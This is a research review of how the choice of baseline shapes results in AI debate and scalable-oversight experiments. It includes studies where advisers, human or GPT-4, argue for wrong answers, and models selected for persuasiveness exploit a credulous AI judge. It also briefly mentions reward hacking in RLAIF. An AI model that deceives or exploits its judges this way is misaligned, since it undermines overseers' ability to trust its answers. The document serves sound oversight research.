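# Choice of baseline in comparisons of AI oversight protocols

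## The baselines debate is measured against

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for having a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, evaluate the answers of a stronger model. In debate, the best known of these protocols, two models argue with each other in front of the judge, who then gives a verdict. To test whether debate works, experimenters use questions whose answers they already know. They compare how often the judge is right after a debate with how often the judge is right under some other arrangement, called the baseline. Researchers have used at least five baselines, and the same debate score can be much better than one and worse than another.

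These experiments address a problem with how developers now train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training strengthens the behaviour they rate highly. That works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably check for safety or for whether it follows the user's instructions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses the term scalable oversight for the ability to keep supervising models reliably once they reach or pass human level.

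The judge can also be an AI, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where the judge's verdicts supply the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it natural that a developer would use its previous model to judge the training of the next one. A model rewarded for convincing the judge can learn to exploit an AI's mistakes, just as it can a human's, so that the verdicts become more favorable while the answers get worse.

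Experimenters need a stand-in for this gap between model and judge. Some hide information from the judge, and others pair a strong model with a weak one. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, with tasks on which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants have to get good answers out of the model without expert help. Experts, or an answer key in their place, are used only at the end to mark the results.

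### One round of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can rule on a small claim like the last one. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to test whether this holds in any particular setting.

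Most of the experiments change one rule by having the experimenters, not the debaters, decide who defends which answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual steps. The judge gets a question about a science-fiction story, with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, and each debater is assigned one of them to defend. The debaters can read the story but the judge can't, which makes this a hidden-source task.

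In each round, the two debaters write at the same time, up to 150 words each, having seen only the earlier rounds. They can quote the story. A program checks every quote against the text and marks it as verified or unverified, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotes. After three rounds, the judge reads the whole transcript and picks one of two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

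### The judge alone

The simplest baseline is the unassisted judge, who sees the question and the two answers but gets no help from a stronger model. Khan and colleagues call this judge "naive". Comparing debate with this baseline tests whether debate helps the judge at all.

How hard it is to beat the unassisted judge depends on the task. On a hidden-source task, this judge has little except the wording of the answers to go on, so its score should be near 50%. Khan and colleagues used this baseline partly to check for contamination, because a judge model that had seen the stories in training would do suspiciously well. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call it a weak baseline because a judge who has read a debate has also read parts of the story. A gain over it may only mean that the judge saw some quotes.

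When the judge can see everything the debaters see, as with a mathematics problem, an unassisted judge can try to solve the problem directly. To improve on that baseline, debate has to provide something beyond access to a text.

Direct answering with the source is the opposite baseline, in which the same judge gets the full text and answers without debaters. Khan and colleagues call this the "expert" judge and treat it as a reasonable upper bound. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls it question answering "with article". The difference between this baseline's score and the debate score measures how much accuracy the judge loses by hearing about the text from debaters instead of reading it.

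This baseline applies only to tasks where a source text can be hidden from the judge. Debate might in principle beat it, because a weak judge can lose track of details in a long story, and a debater who points to the right sentence could help more than the whole text does. Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would be a score well above the unassisted judge's, or even one that matches or beats the score of the judge who has the article.

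### One adviser instead of two

Neither of those baselines involves a stronger model, so they can't isolate what the second debater contributes. To measure that, experimenters remove one debater and let the judge listen to a single adviser. What the result means depends on who picks the adviser's answer.

In forced consultancy, the experimenters choose which answer the adviser argues for, and half the time they choose the wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this setup in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a worst-case version of RLHF. They used an even split so that the judge starts from the same odds as in a debate. The judge can question the adviser. They also doubled the adviser's length limits so that one adviser could write and quote as much per round as two debaters together.

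Comparing debate with forced consultancy tests whether an opponent protects the judge from a misleading adviser. An adviser assigned a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, and the judge, who hasn't read the story, may not think to ask about it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring that passage up. This matters for safety, but the comparison favors debate because on half the questions the judge in forced consultancy hears only the case for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues regard a win for debate here as worth knowing but of little use for ranking protocols, and Kenton and colleagues call forced consultancy a likely weak baseline for the same reason.

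In open consultancy, the adviser works out its own answer and then defends it, much as a chatbot does when someone asks it a question and wants reasons. Comparing debate with open consultancy tests whether debate is better than ordinary advice. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer it as the cleaner baseline because it removes the opponent without making the adviser argue for an answer it would not endorse.

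The term "consultancy" has been used for two different baselines. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that it first meant an adviser trained to be as convincing as possible, whereas Kenton and colleagues used an adviser without that training. There is a separate dispute over how the choice of answer should work and whether it is safe with a deceptive model.

In the last baseline, the stronger model chooses an answer freely and the judge always believes it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this protocol OpenTrust. They expect it to beat any real protocol when the judge is weak and the model is strong, because current models are mostly truthful. In their small test on grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. They offer this as a warning about using judge accuracy to measure protocols, since OpenTrust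 amounts to no oversight.

Recchia and colleagues draw the more practical conclusion that researchers should check whether a protocol outperforms simply deferring to the model. If it doesn't, the judge's work made the answers worse. Bowman and colleagues had made both kinds of comparison in a study where people chatted with a model, without debate. People who had the model's help scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

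### What the advisers' baselines score

A little algebra shows why the baselines with an adviser give such different results. Let *h* be the probability that the judge sides with an adviser who defends the correct answer, and let *d* be the probability that the judge sides with an adviser who defends the wrong one. The judge's verdict is correct with probability *h* when the adviser is right, and with probability 1 − *d* when the adviser is wrong, since the judge must then reject the adviser's answer.

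Forced consultancy weights the two cases equally, so its accuracy is

½*h* + ½(1 − *d*) = ½ + (*h* − *d*)/2.

Only the difference between *h* and *d* matters here. A judge who believes every adviser and a judge who believes none both score 50%.

The results of Michael and colleagues give a quick check. With GPT-4 as the adviser, their human judges were right 74% of the time when it defended the correct answer and 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one. So *h* is 0.74 and *d* is 0.13, and the formula gives 80.5%. They reported 80%. (It may look odd that the judges did better against the dishonest adviser. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, and that catching it in a lie gave the answer away.)

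In open consultancy the two cases no longer have equal weight. If the adviser chooses the correct answer with probability *p*, the accuracy is

*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge follows the adviser 90% of the time whether the adviser is right or wrong, so *h* = *d* = 0.9. Let *p* be 0.88, because the adviser in Kenton and colleagues' (2024) experiments chose correctly on 88% of hidden-source tasks. (It chose correctly on 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.) Suppose the same judge scores 75% after debates.

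| Baseline | Accuracy formula | Score | Gain from debate at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced consultancy | ½ + (*h* − *d*)/2 | 50% | +25 points |
| Open consultancy | *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) | 80.4% | −5.4 points |
| Adopting the model's answer | *p* | 88% | −13 points |

The judge and the debates are the same in every row. This judge can't tell good advice from bad, which forced consultancy fully reveals. Open consultancy mostly hides it because the adviser is usually right and the judge usually agrees. Compared with always deferring to the adviser, the judge gains 1.2% of the questions by rejecting wrong advice and loses 8.8% by rejecting correct advice, so accuracy falls from 88% to 80.4%.

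The 25-point gain and the loss are both accurate reports of the same experiment. The gain is relevant to researchers who worry about a future model misleading its judge, and the loss is relevant to those deciding whether to run debates with today's models on questions like these.

Open consultancy isn't always the harder baseline to beat. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

open − forced = (*p* − ½)(*h* + *d* − 1).

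With an adviser who is right more than half the time, open consultancy scores higher than forced consultancy only if *h* + *d* is above 1, meaning the judge tends to agree with advisers in general. The judges who faced GPT-4 were suspicious, with *h* + *d* at 0.87. If GPT-4 had chosen its own answers and been right 88% of the time, open consultancy would have scored 75.6% under the formula, below the 80.5% for forced consultancy. The 75.6% is hypothetical, but it shows that nobody can rank the two baselines without knowing how credulous the judge is.

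These calculations use the same *d* for both kinds of consultancy, which isn't quite accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges did about equally well with both kinds of adviser when the advice was correct, but when it was wrong, they did worse with advisers who had chosen the answer themselves. The suggested explanation is that a model picks wrong answers mainly on hard questions, where the judge is also more likely to make mistakes, while random assignment gives advisers wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike.

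The true *d* is therefore probably higher for open consultancy than for forced consultancy, and the formula somewhat overstates open consultancy's score. The error is small in the invented example because the adviser is wrong on only 12% of the questions. Even if the judge accepted every wrong answer, the score would fall only from 80.4% to 79.2%. With a more discerning judge or a less accurate adviser, the error could be several percentage points.

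### The share of the gap recovered

A gain in points is hard to compare across tasks, because 5 points mean more when only 10 were available. Many researchers therefore report what share of the available improvement a protocol achieves:

share recovered = (debate − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor and ceiling are the baselines the researcher expects to mark the worst and best possible results. A share of 0 means debate did no better than the floor, and a share of 1 means it reached the ceiling.

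The measure comes from Burns and colleagues, who called it "performance gap recovered" and used it to evaluate a strong model trained on labels from a weak one. Their floor was the weak model's own performance, and their ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Khan and colleagues applied the formula to debate, with the unassisted judge as the floor and the judge who reads the story as the ceiling. They reported that debate recovered about 60% of the gap.

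Dividing by the gap doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline and can make it worse. Suppose a judge with the source scores 90% in the invented example. Debate then recovers 25 of 40 points (62.5%) when forced consultancy is the floor, but −5.4 of 9.6 points (−56%) when open consultancy is the floor. When the floor is close to the ceiling, a small difference in accuracy becomes a large share of the gap.

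The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is a real example of a narrow gap between floor and ceiling. The floor was a model trained with the same AI judge as debate but no opponent, which solved 72.63% of mathematics problems. The ceiling was a model trained against an automatic answer checker, which solved 77.30%. The model trained with debate solved 74.74%, a gain of 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7, or 45% of the gap. This figure is not directly comparable to the 60% that Khan and colleagues found, which is based on how often a judge is right.

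## Human readers with and without the story, 2022 and 2023

In the earliest of these experiments, people wrote the arguments as well as judging them. Language models could not yet argue reliably about a long text, as Samuel Bowman recalled in the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. In 2022, a New York University group that included Bowman twice found that debate did not help readers answer questions about stories. In 2023, another group from the university, also including Bowman, found that it did. The baseline was different because the 2023 judges, unlike the 2022 readers, could not look at the story themselves.

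All the story questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Many of the questions require understanding the whole story, so readers can seldom answer them with a quick keyword search.

### Readers who could skim the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories in full. For each question, a writer had to defend either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. The writer had 500 characters for the argument and could support it with up to three quotes. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader picked their answer, five times as large for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend. Writers did not respond to each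 other, so each debate consisted only of two opening statements.

The judges were 194 crowd workers. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. Every judge could open the whole story while the timer ran. On some questions they had only the story. On others they also had the writers' quotes for both answers, and clicking on a quote took them to its place in the text. On the rest they had the story, the quotes and the arguments.

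So none of these readers was an unassisted judge in the sense used for hidden-source tasks. The lower baseline was direct answering with the source, in a hurry. The higher one added a guide to where in the story to look. Parrish and colleagues broke the results down by who had found the wrong answer tempting in earlier tests, people with little time or people who had read the whole story:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotes | Story, quotes and arguments |
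|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Debate scored 1.0 to 5.2 points higher than the story alone, but 1.6 to 4.6 points lower than the story with the quotes. Parrish and colleagues wanted to know whether the arguments helped, so the quotes belong in the baseline, because readers of the arguments had them too. Without the story-and-quotes condition, the experiment would have looked like a modest success for debate.

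Readers don't seem to have spent long on the arguments. The median reader took 54 seconds to answer with the quotes alone and 57 seconds with the quotes and arguments. In a survey of 91 of the workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. These 21 were no different in accuracy from the workers who used the arguments.

The 90-second limit probably does not explain the finding, because pilot runs with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same results. Extra time helped most when readers had only the story, so a longer limit would have made the lower baseline harder to beat.

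Parrish and colleagues also raised the possibility that debate needs rebuttals, and tested it six months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. Judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with five minutes for each and access to the story throughout. The comparison group had the story and all the quotes but no arguments. This time no group had the story alone, because the one-turn study had already shown that quotes help.

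The judges could also abstain. Those without arguments were right on 74.8% of questions and wrong on 17.5%. Those who had read both rounds of argument were right on 72.2% and wrong on 20.7%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues then changed the bonuses so that answering paid off only for a judge who was at least 75% sure. After that change, both groups were right about 83% of the time, leaving out abstentions.

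The way the judges were recruited probably made this baseline harder to beat. From a pilot group of 32, Parrish and colleagues chose the 16 people who were most accurate after seeing the story. This favors people who can find things in a text quickly, and who therefore need a debater less.

They concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension. Their baseline supports only the narrower conclusion that arguments did not help a capable reader who had five minutes with the text and someone else's selection of the relevant passages. Neither study's main experiment included a judge who couldn't open the text, so the conclusion doesn't cover that case.

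### A model's help instead of a debate

Bowman and colleagues also let people skim. Their participants had five minutes per question with the story open, and they could chat with a language model that had the story in its context. The model had no assigned answer and no opponent. There were four answers to choose from instead of two, so guessing would score 25%. The results on QuALITY show how far one score can move against different baselines:

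| Who answered | Accuracy | Gain of a person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, five minutes | 48.6% | +28.2 points |
| Model alone, asked directly | 59.2% | +17.6 points |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% | +9.9 points |
| Person with the model | 76.8% | – |
| People with unlimited time (published estimate) | 93.5% | −16.7 points |

The gain of up to 36 points over unaided people comes from pooled answers, weighted by each participant's confidence. These answers scored 86.0% with the model's help and 50.0% without it.

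Copying alone cannot explain the participants' gain over unaided people, because they also beat the model by 10 points. They must have caught some of its mistakes. A comparison only with unaided people could not have shown this, since someone who knew nothing about the story would go from 25% to 59.2% by repeating the model's answers. Participants had a similar lead over the model on MMLU, a set of exam questions with no story to skim. They scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, whose own best score was 65.6%.

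The unaided score also depended on which readers were included. One of the five people who worked on the QuALITY questions scored 89% unaided, well above the model's score. Including this reader would have raised the unaided average from 48.6% to about 57%. Bowman and colleagues excluded the reader because the experiment was meant for people who know less than the model. They acknowledge that excluding their best performers makes it harder to notice cases where the model does not help.

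Participants kept notes on what worked. One found that the most reliable method for stories was to ask for a quote containing the answer and then check it against the text, which requires having the text. The quotes served much the same purpose for Parrish's readers.

### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues removed that check by showing judges only the arguments and whatever passages the debaters chose to quote. They also used harder questions. On each one, most people with 45 seconds to search the story had chosen wrongly, while everyone with unlimited time had chosen correctly. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story might answer.

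The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. They served as debaters on some stories and judges on others. The judge began each session by giving a probability for each of the two answers. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge chose to stop. The judge could ask questions, demand a longer quote or say which point still needed an answer.

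A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes. In forced consultancy, the single adviser had twice those limits, 1,500 characters per turn with up to 500 of quotes.

Judges competed for a place on a leaderboard, with the score

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right at once scores 0. One who stops immediately at 50–50 scores −1. A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6. The logarithm has the property that judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe, because the penalty for misplaced confidence grows so steeply.

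The penalty of 0.05 per extra round helps preserve the comparison with the baseline, because in an endless debate the debaters would eventually quote the entire story and the judge would become an ordinary reader. The penalty is small, though. The researchers estimate that a judge who is 90% sure should continue for another round if it is likely to add even two percentage points of confidence.

No group of judges answered without help, so the unassisted baseline comes from the probabilities that judges gave before the arguments began. These were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. The judges had almost no idea which answer was right, so they would have scored about 50% without the arguments.

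The 50% floor for human judges is inferred from what they said they believed, and a forced guess can sometimes do better. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a model judging pairs of QuALITY answers scored about 67% with neither the story nor any arguments. The 50% floor therefore can't be assumed for model judges without testing them.

### Why the adviser is wrong half the time

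Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed forced consultancy only in June. Julian Michael later said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the study was the first to use consultancy as a baseline for debate.

The even split was meant to imitate RLHF at its worst and to give the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. Researchers had already seen RLHF produce an early form of dishonesty called sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Michael and colleagues had the adviser argue outright for the wrong answer rather than wait for worse dishonesty to develop by itself.

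The starting odds matter because in a debate both answers have a defender, so the mere fact that someone defends an answer tells the judge nothing. An adviser who is usually right would let the judge score well just by agreeing, without weighing a single argument. With even odds, anything above 50% has to come out of the conversation. (An adviser who was always wrong would be easier to deal with than one who is wrong half the time, because a judge who knew this could just pick the other answer.)

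Michael and colleagues accepted that a real model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. Later critics of the even split began their arguments with this point.

In the 2023 talk, Bowman said the debates had two safeguards against a false verdict. Judges were supposed to stay unsure until they had seen a fully satisfactory case, and an opponent attacked anything they might wrongly rely on. The forced consultancy baseline was meant to isolate the opponent's effect, so it held judges to the same standard but removed the opponent.

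The judges were demanding. In feedback sessions they advised each other to ask an adviser for the lines around a quote, ask about parts of the story the adviser hadn't mentioned, or present a rival version of events and see how the adviser responded. Forced consultancy in this study was closer to a cross-examination than to reading a one-sided essay, which makes it a harder baseline to beat than the name suggests.

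### Debate's gain under each baseline

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of forced consultancies.

They estimated a ceiling of 92.5%, allowing for questions whose official answer was disputable or wrong. They based the estimate on how debaters who had read the story rated the answers. It stands in for the accuracy of direct answering with the source, although nobody in the experiment answered under that condition.

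| Baseline | Its score | Gain from human debate (84%) | Gain from GPT-4 debate (78%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | about 50% | +34 points | +28 points |
| Forced consultancy, human adviser | 74% | +10 points | – |
| Forced consultancy, GPT-4 adviser | 80% | – | −2 points |
| Estimated ceiling | 92.5% | −8.5 points | −14.5 points |

Human debate closed 80% of the gap between the unassisted judge and the ceiling, and 54% of the gap when forced consultancy was the baseline.

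The larger gain is also much more certain than the smaller one. An accuracy of 84% over 154 debates is far higher than guessing could plausibly produce. The 10-point gain over forced consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, so if the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that gain, calculated from the number of sessions, runs from about 0 to about 21 points. The 2-point deficit with GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

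The smaller gain is harder to interpret because forced consultancy was introduced late. The mix of judges changed over the months, and when Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between individual judges, the p-value rose slightly, to 0.0487. That adjustment doesn't account for the effects of practice. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced at human debates but still learning consultancy, which would make the baseline look worse. But the debate score includes sessions from the early months, when everyone was new to the task, which would lower that score. It isn't possible to tell from these data which effect was larger.

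Judges did better in debate than in consultancy despite seeing less of the story, so the gain can't be explained by two debaters showing them more of it. Over a whole session, judges saw 3.5% of the story in debate and 5.8% in consultancy. Two debaters together quoted 362 characters of new text per round, while a human adviser quoted 402. Consultancies also lasted longer, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7 for debates.

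The protocols compare less favorably with the unassisted judge on the leaderboard score. A judge who declared 50–50 and stopped immediately would score −1. Human debate did better, averaging −0.89. Human consultancy averaged −1.24, GPT-4 debate −1.20 and GPT-4 consultancy −1.16, all worse than having no conversation.

Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time but scored worse than a coin flip, mainly because they were often confident when they were wrong. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of their score. Before that penalty, a judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would average −0.83, far better than these judges did. By accuracy, all four arrangements were at least 24 points above the unassisted judge, but only human debate was above it on a measure that counts confidence and time.

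### Honest and dishonest advisers

Human advisers with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, which implies about 88% accuracy with honest advisers if honest and dishonest advisers were equally common. When GPT-4 was the adviser, judges did better when the advice was dishonest.

The baseline was 6 points lower with human advisers than with GPT-4 because people were better at lying. Debate scored 6 points higher with human debaters. The weaker baseline and the better debates contributed equally to debate's change from 2 points below the baseline to 10 points above it.

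Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that greater skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, in which case debate's advantage should grow as models improve. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only two levels of skill, and neither of the GPT-4 scores differed significantly from either of the human ones. GPT-4 also differed from the people in more than how well it argued. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as they did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges complained that they couldn't get it to produce new evidence.

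The split also gives a rough estimate of judges' accuracy under open consultancy. If the human advisers had chosen their own answers, been right 92.5% of the time (the estimated ceiling for someone who has read the story), and been trusted as much as before, judges' accuracy would have been 0.925 × 0.88 + 0.075 × 0.60, or about 86%, slightly higher than with debate. The 10-point gain therefore depends on making advisers defend the wrong answer far more often than they would choose it.

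### Where the verdicts went wrong

Michael and colleagues read the human sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In consultancy, the most common cause, present in 52% of the mistakes, was that the judge never got a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive passage.

Debates failed for other reasons. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence or used it badly. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the debate ended just after the judge had switched sides, again with no chance for a reply.

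Michael and colleagues argue from this that debate's errors are easier to fix. A rule could force judges to wait another round, and better debaters would miss less evidence, while better advisers, they say, would hide the decisive passage more effectively. The argument has two weaknesses. Greater skill would also help the dishonest debater, as they point out, and the percentages come from only about 25 mistaken verdicts under each protocol, so the 52% is roughly 13 sessions.

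Bowman was less hopeful in his talk. Reaching 84% had taken months of work with students who came in for several hours a week, and judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. He saw no easy way left to make the method really robust.

### What else changed between 2022 and 2023

It would be neat to say that debate failed in 2022 because readers had the story and succeeded in 2023 because they didn't. Michael and colleagues do think this mattered. A reader who can skim the text may learn more from it than from the debaters, and so pay them little attention. (They describe both of the earlier studies as allowing 90 seconds, but the two-turn study allowed five minutes, so its readers were even better placed to ignore the arguments.)

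Several other things changed between the 2022 and 2023 studies. The 2022 debates stopped after one or two turns, so a writer could make a misleading claim in the last turn and never have to defend it. In 2023 the judge could always ask for another round and could also question the debaters, which the 2022 judges could not do. Freelance writers wrote the 2022 arguments, and in the two-turn study the rebuttal writers worked from someone else's opening argument. Most of the 2023 debaters were competitive debaters who followed a debate through to the end. The 2023 judges had months of practice and regular feedback, whereas the crowd workers in the one-turn study learned only whether each answer was right. The questions also differed, so Michael and colleagues warn against comparing the accuracies directly.

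The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues measured how much arguments help judges who already have the quotes. Michael and colleagues compared debate with no help at all, and with help from a single adviser who has no opponent. Their study had no condition in which judges saw the quotes without the arguments, so part of the 34-point gain may come from the quotes alone.

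The missing comparison is between judges who see only the quotes and judges who see the quotes and the arguments, with neither group able to read the story. Parrish and colleagues came close to it in the pilot for their two-turn study. The 32 judges in the pilot gave their first two verdicts before they could open the story, some with arguments and some with only the quotes. Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to set the time limit and choose the judges for the main experiment, in which everyone could read the story.

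## Language-model debaters and an easily persuaded judge, 2024

By the end of 2023, language models could argue about a long story well enough to replace the students. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for both debaters and for the single adviser, with both AI and human judges. Debate beat forced consultancy by 22 percentage points with the AI judge but by only 10 with human judges. Much of the gap between these margins comes from the baseline, because the AI judge accepted almost any claim an adviser made.

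An adviser could write twice as much per round as a debater, so both protocols gave the judge the same amount to read. The AI judge read every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, because AI judges tend to favor answers in one position.

Khan and colleagues chose the 21 human judges from 30 recruits for how closely they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts, not for accuracy. In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions without learning whether they were right. In some sessions they could question the models themselves, and in others they read a finished transcript in which GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the adviser in their place.

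### Sixteen drafts of every argument

Khan and colleagues studied how each protocol performs as models become more persuasive. They increased persuasiveness mainly through best-of-N sampling, which needs no training. The model writes N versions of its argument for a round, another model rates how well each would persuade the judge, and only the top-rated version goes into the transcript. In the main results, N was 16.

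The rating model was also GPT-4-Turbo and, like the judge, had no access to the story. In debates, it received each draft with a stock reply in which the opponent only asserted the other answer, then gave the probability that the drafter's answer was correct. In one example, two drafts about a narrator's opinion of a supposed alien scored 99.98% and 95.4%, so the first was the better choice.

The rating model scored each draft on persuasiveness, regardless of which answer it supported. With best-of-16, an adviser arguing for the wrong answer therefore uses the most convincing of 16 misleading arguments, as rated by a copy of the judge.

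### The same debates before two kinds of judge

| Baseline | AI judge | Gain from debate (76%) | Human judges | Gain from debate (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | 48% | +28 points | 60% | +28 points |
| Forced consultancy | 54% | +22 points | 78% | +10 points |
| Direct answering with the source | 92.5% | −16.5 points | 89% (published figure) | −1 point |

The human judges scored 12 points higher than the AI judge both when they had to guess and after a debate. With a single adviser (forced consultancy), they scored 24 points higher, so replacing the AI judge with people raised this baseline twice as much as it raised the debate score.

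Two of the human baselines are less reliable than the rest. The unassisted score comes from a separate set of 24 questions. The score for people with access to the source text comes from the original QuALITY testers, who chose among four answers rather than two. Khan and colleagues expected this score to be too low for their questions, because they had kept only those that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly.

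The true loss compared with reading the story is therefore probably more than one point. The ceiling also affects the share of the gap recovered, which for human judges is 97% with a ceiling of 89% and would be 80% with a ceiling of 95%.

The AI scores come from the same 47 questions as the human debates, so each question is worth about 2 points. Khan and colleagues repeated the AI comparison on 400 questions, and debate again did better than forced consultancy.

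Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reported that AI judges scored 76% with debate and 54% in "debate-free tests". The 54% is the score for forced consultancy, in which the judge has an adviser. The article left out the adviser, so "debate-free tests" sounds like a judge working alone, but that judge scored 48%.

### Why better persuaders lower the baseline

As N increased, the AI judge sided with advisers more often, and its accuracy in forced consultancy fell because selecting for persuasion raised its acceptance of wrong advice (*d*) more than its acceptance of correct advice (*h*). Accuracy in forced consultancy is ½ + (*h* − *d*)/2.

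Khan and colleagues suggest that this happens because models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, which leaves *h* little room to rise, but argue poorly for wrong ones. In their early trials, models defending a wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. Conceding shows the judge which answer is right, and a rating model that selects persuasive arguments would discard concessions.

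In debates, the same selection made the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters, in which the more persuasive ones had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) caution in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the trend is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4.

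The experimenters choose N, and a larger N tends to lower the baseline and raise the debate score. GPT-4-Turbo stopped getting more persuasive at around N = 16, so the advisers in the headline comparison are close to their most misleading. That is reasonable for a worst-case baseline, but the 22-point gap then applies to the worst case rather than to typical advice.

The number of rounds also affects the comparison. Khan and colleagues used three rounds in their main comparison. The AI judge's accuracy in forced consultancy improved as they extended the sessions to six rounds, perhaps because asking more questions made it less deferential. Its accuracy in debate was best after one or two rounds.

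### How much of the gain is credulity

Julian Michael said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this AI judge was "way too exploitable by consultancy". It believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues put the figure at over 90% for the strongest advisers.

Such a judge can't do well in forced consultancy. Let *w* be the share of sessions in which the judge sides with the adviser, which is (*h* + *d*)/2. The accuracy formula can then be written as

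accuracy = ½ + *h* − *w*.

Because *h* is at most 1, accuracy is at most 1.5 − *w*. If the judge accepts 90% of all advice (*w* = 0.9), accuracy is at most 60%. The adviser is wrong in half the sessions and the judge rejects advice in only a tenth of all sessions, so the judge must accept wrong advice in at least 40% of all sessions.

The reported 54% implies that the judge accepted about 94% of the correct advice (*h*) and 86% of the wrong advice (*d*), so it could barely tell them apart. Even if it had accepted all the correct advice, debate would have scored 16 points higher.

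The human judges' scores give another estimate of the effect. If they had outscored the AI judge by 12 points in forced consultancy, as they did elsewhere, they would have scored 66%, but they scored 78%. This suggests that about 12 of the 22 points disappear with less credulous judges and 10 remain. The estimate is rough because people differ from GPT-4-Turbo in more than credulity, but by both calculations over half of the gain comes from the judge's readiness to agree.

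When Khan and colleagues had an AI judge each transcript several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 points in debate but fell by up to half a point in forced consultancy. Majority voting removes mistakes that a judge makes at random, but not those it makes every time.

Khan and colleagues had already found that their judge gave as much weight to unverified quotes as to verified ones, and had rewritten its instructions until it gave the unverified ones less. This helps against invented evidence, but not against selective quoting.

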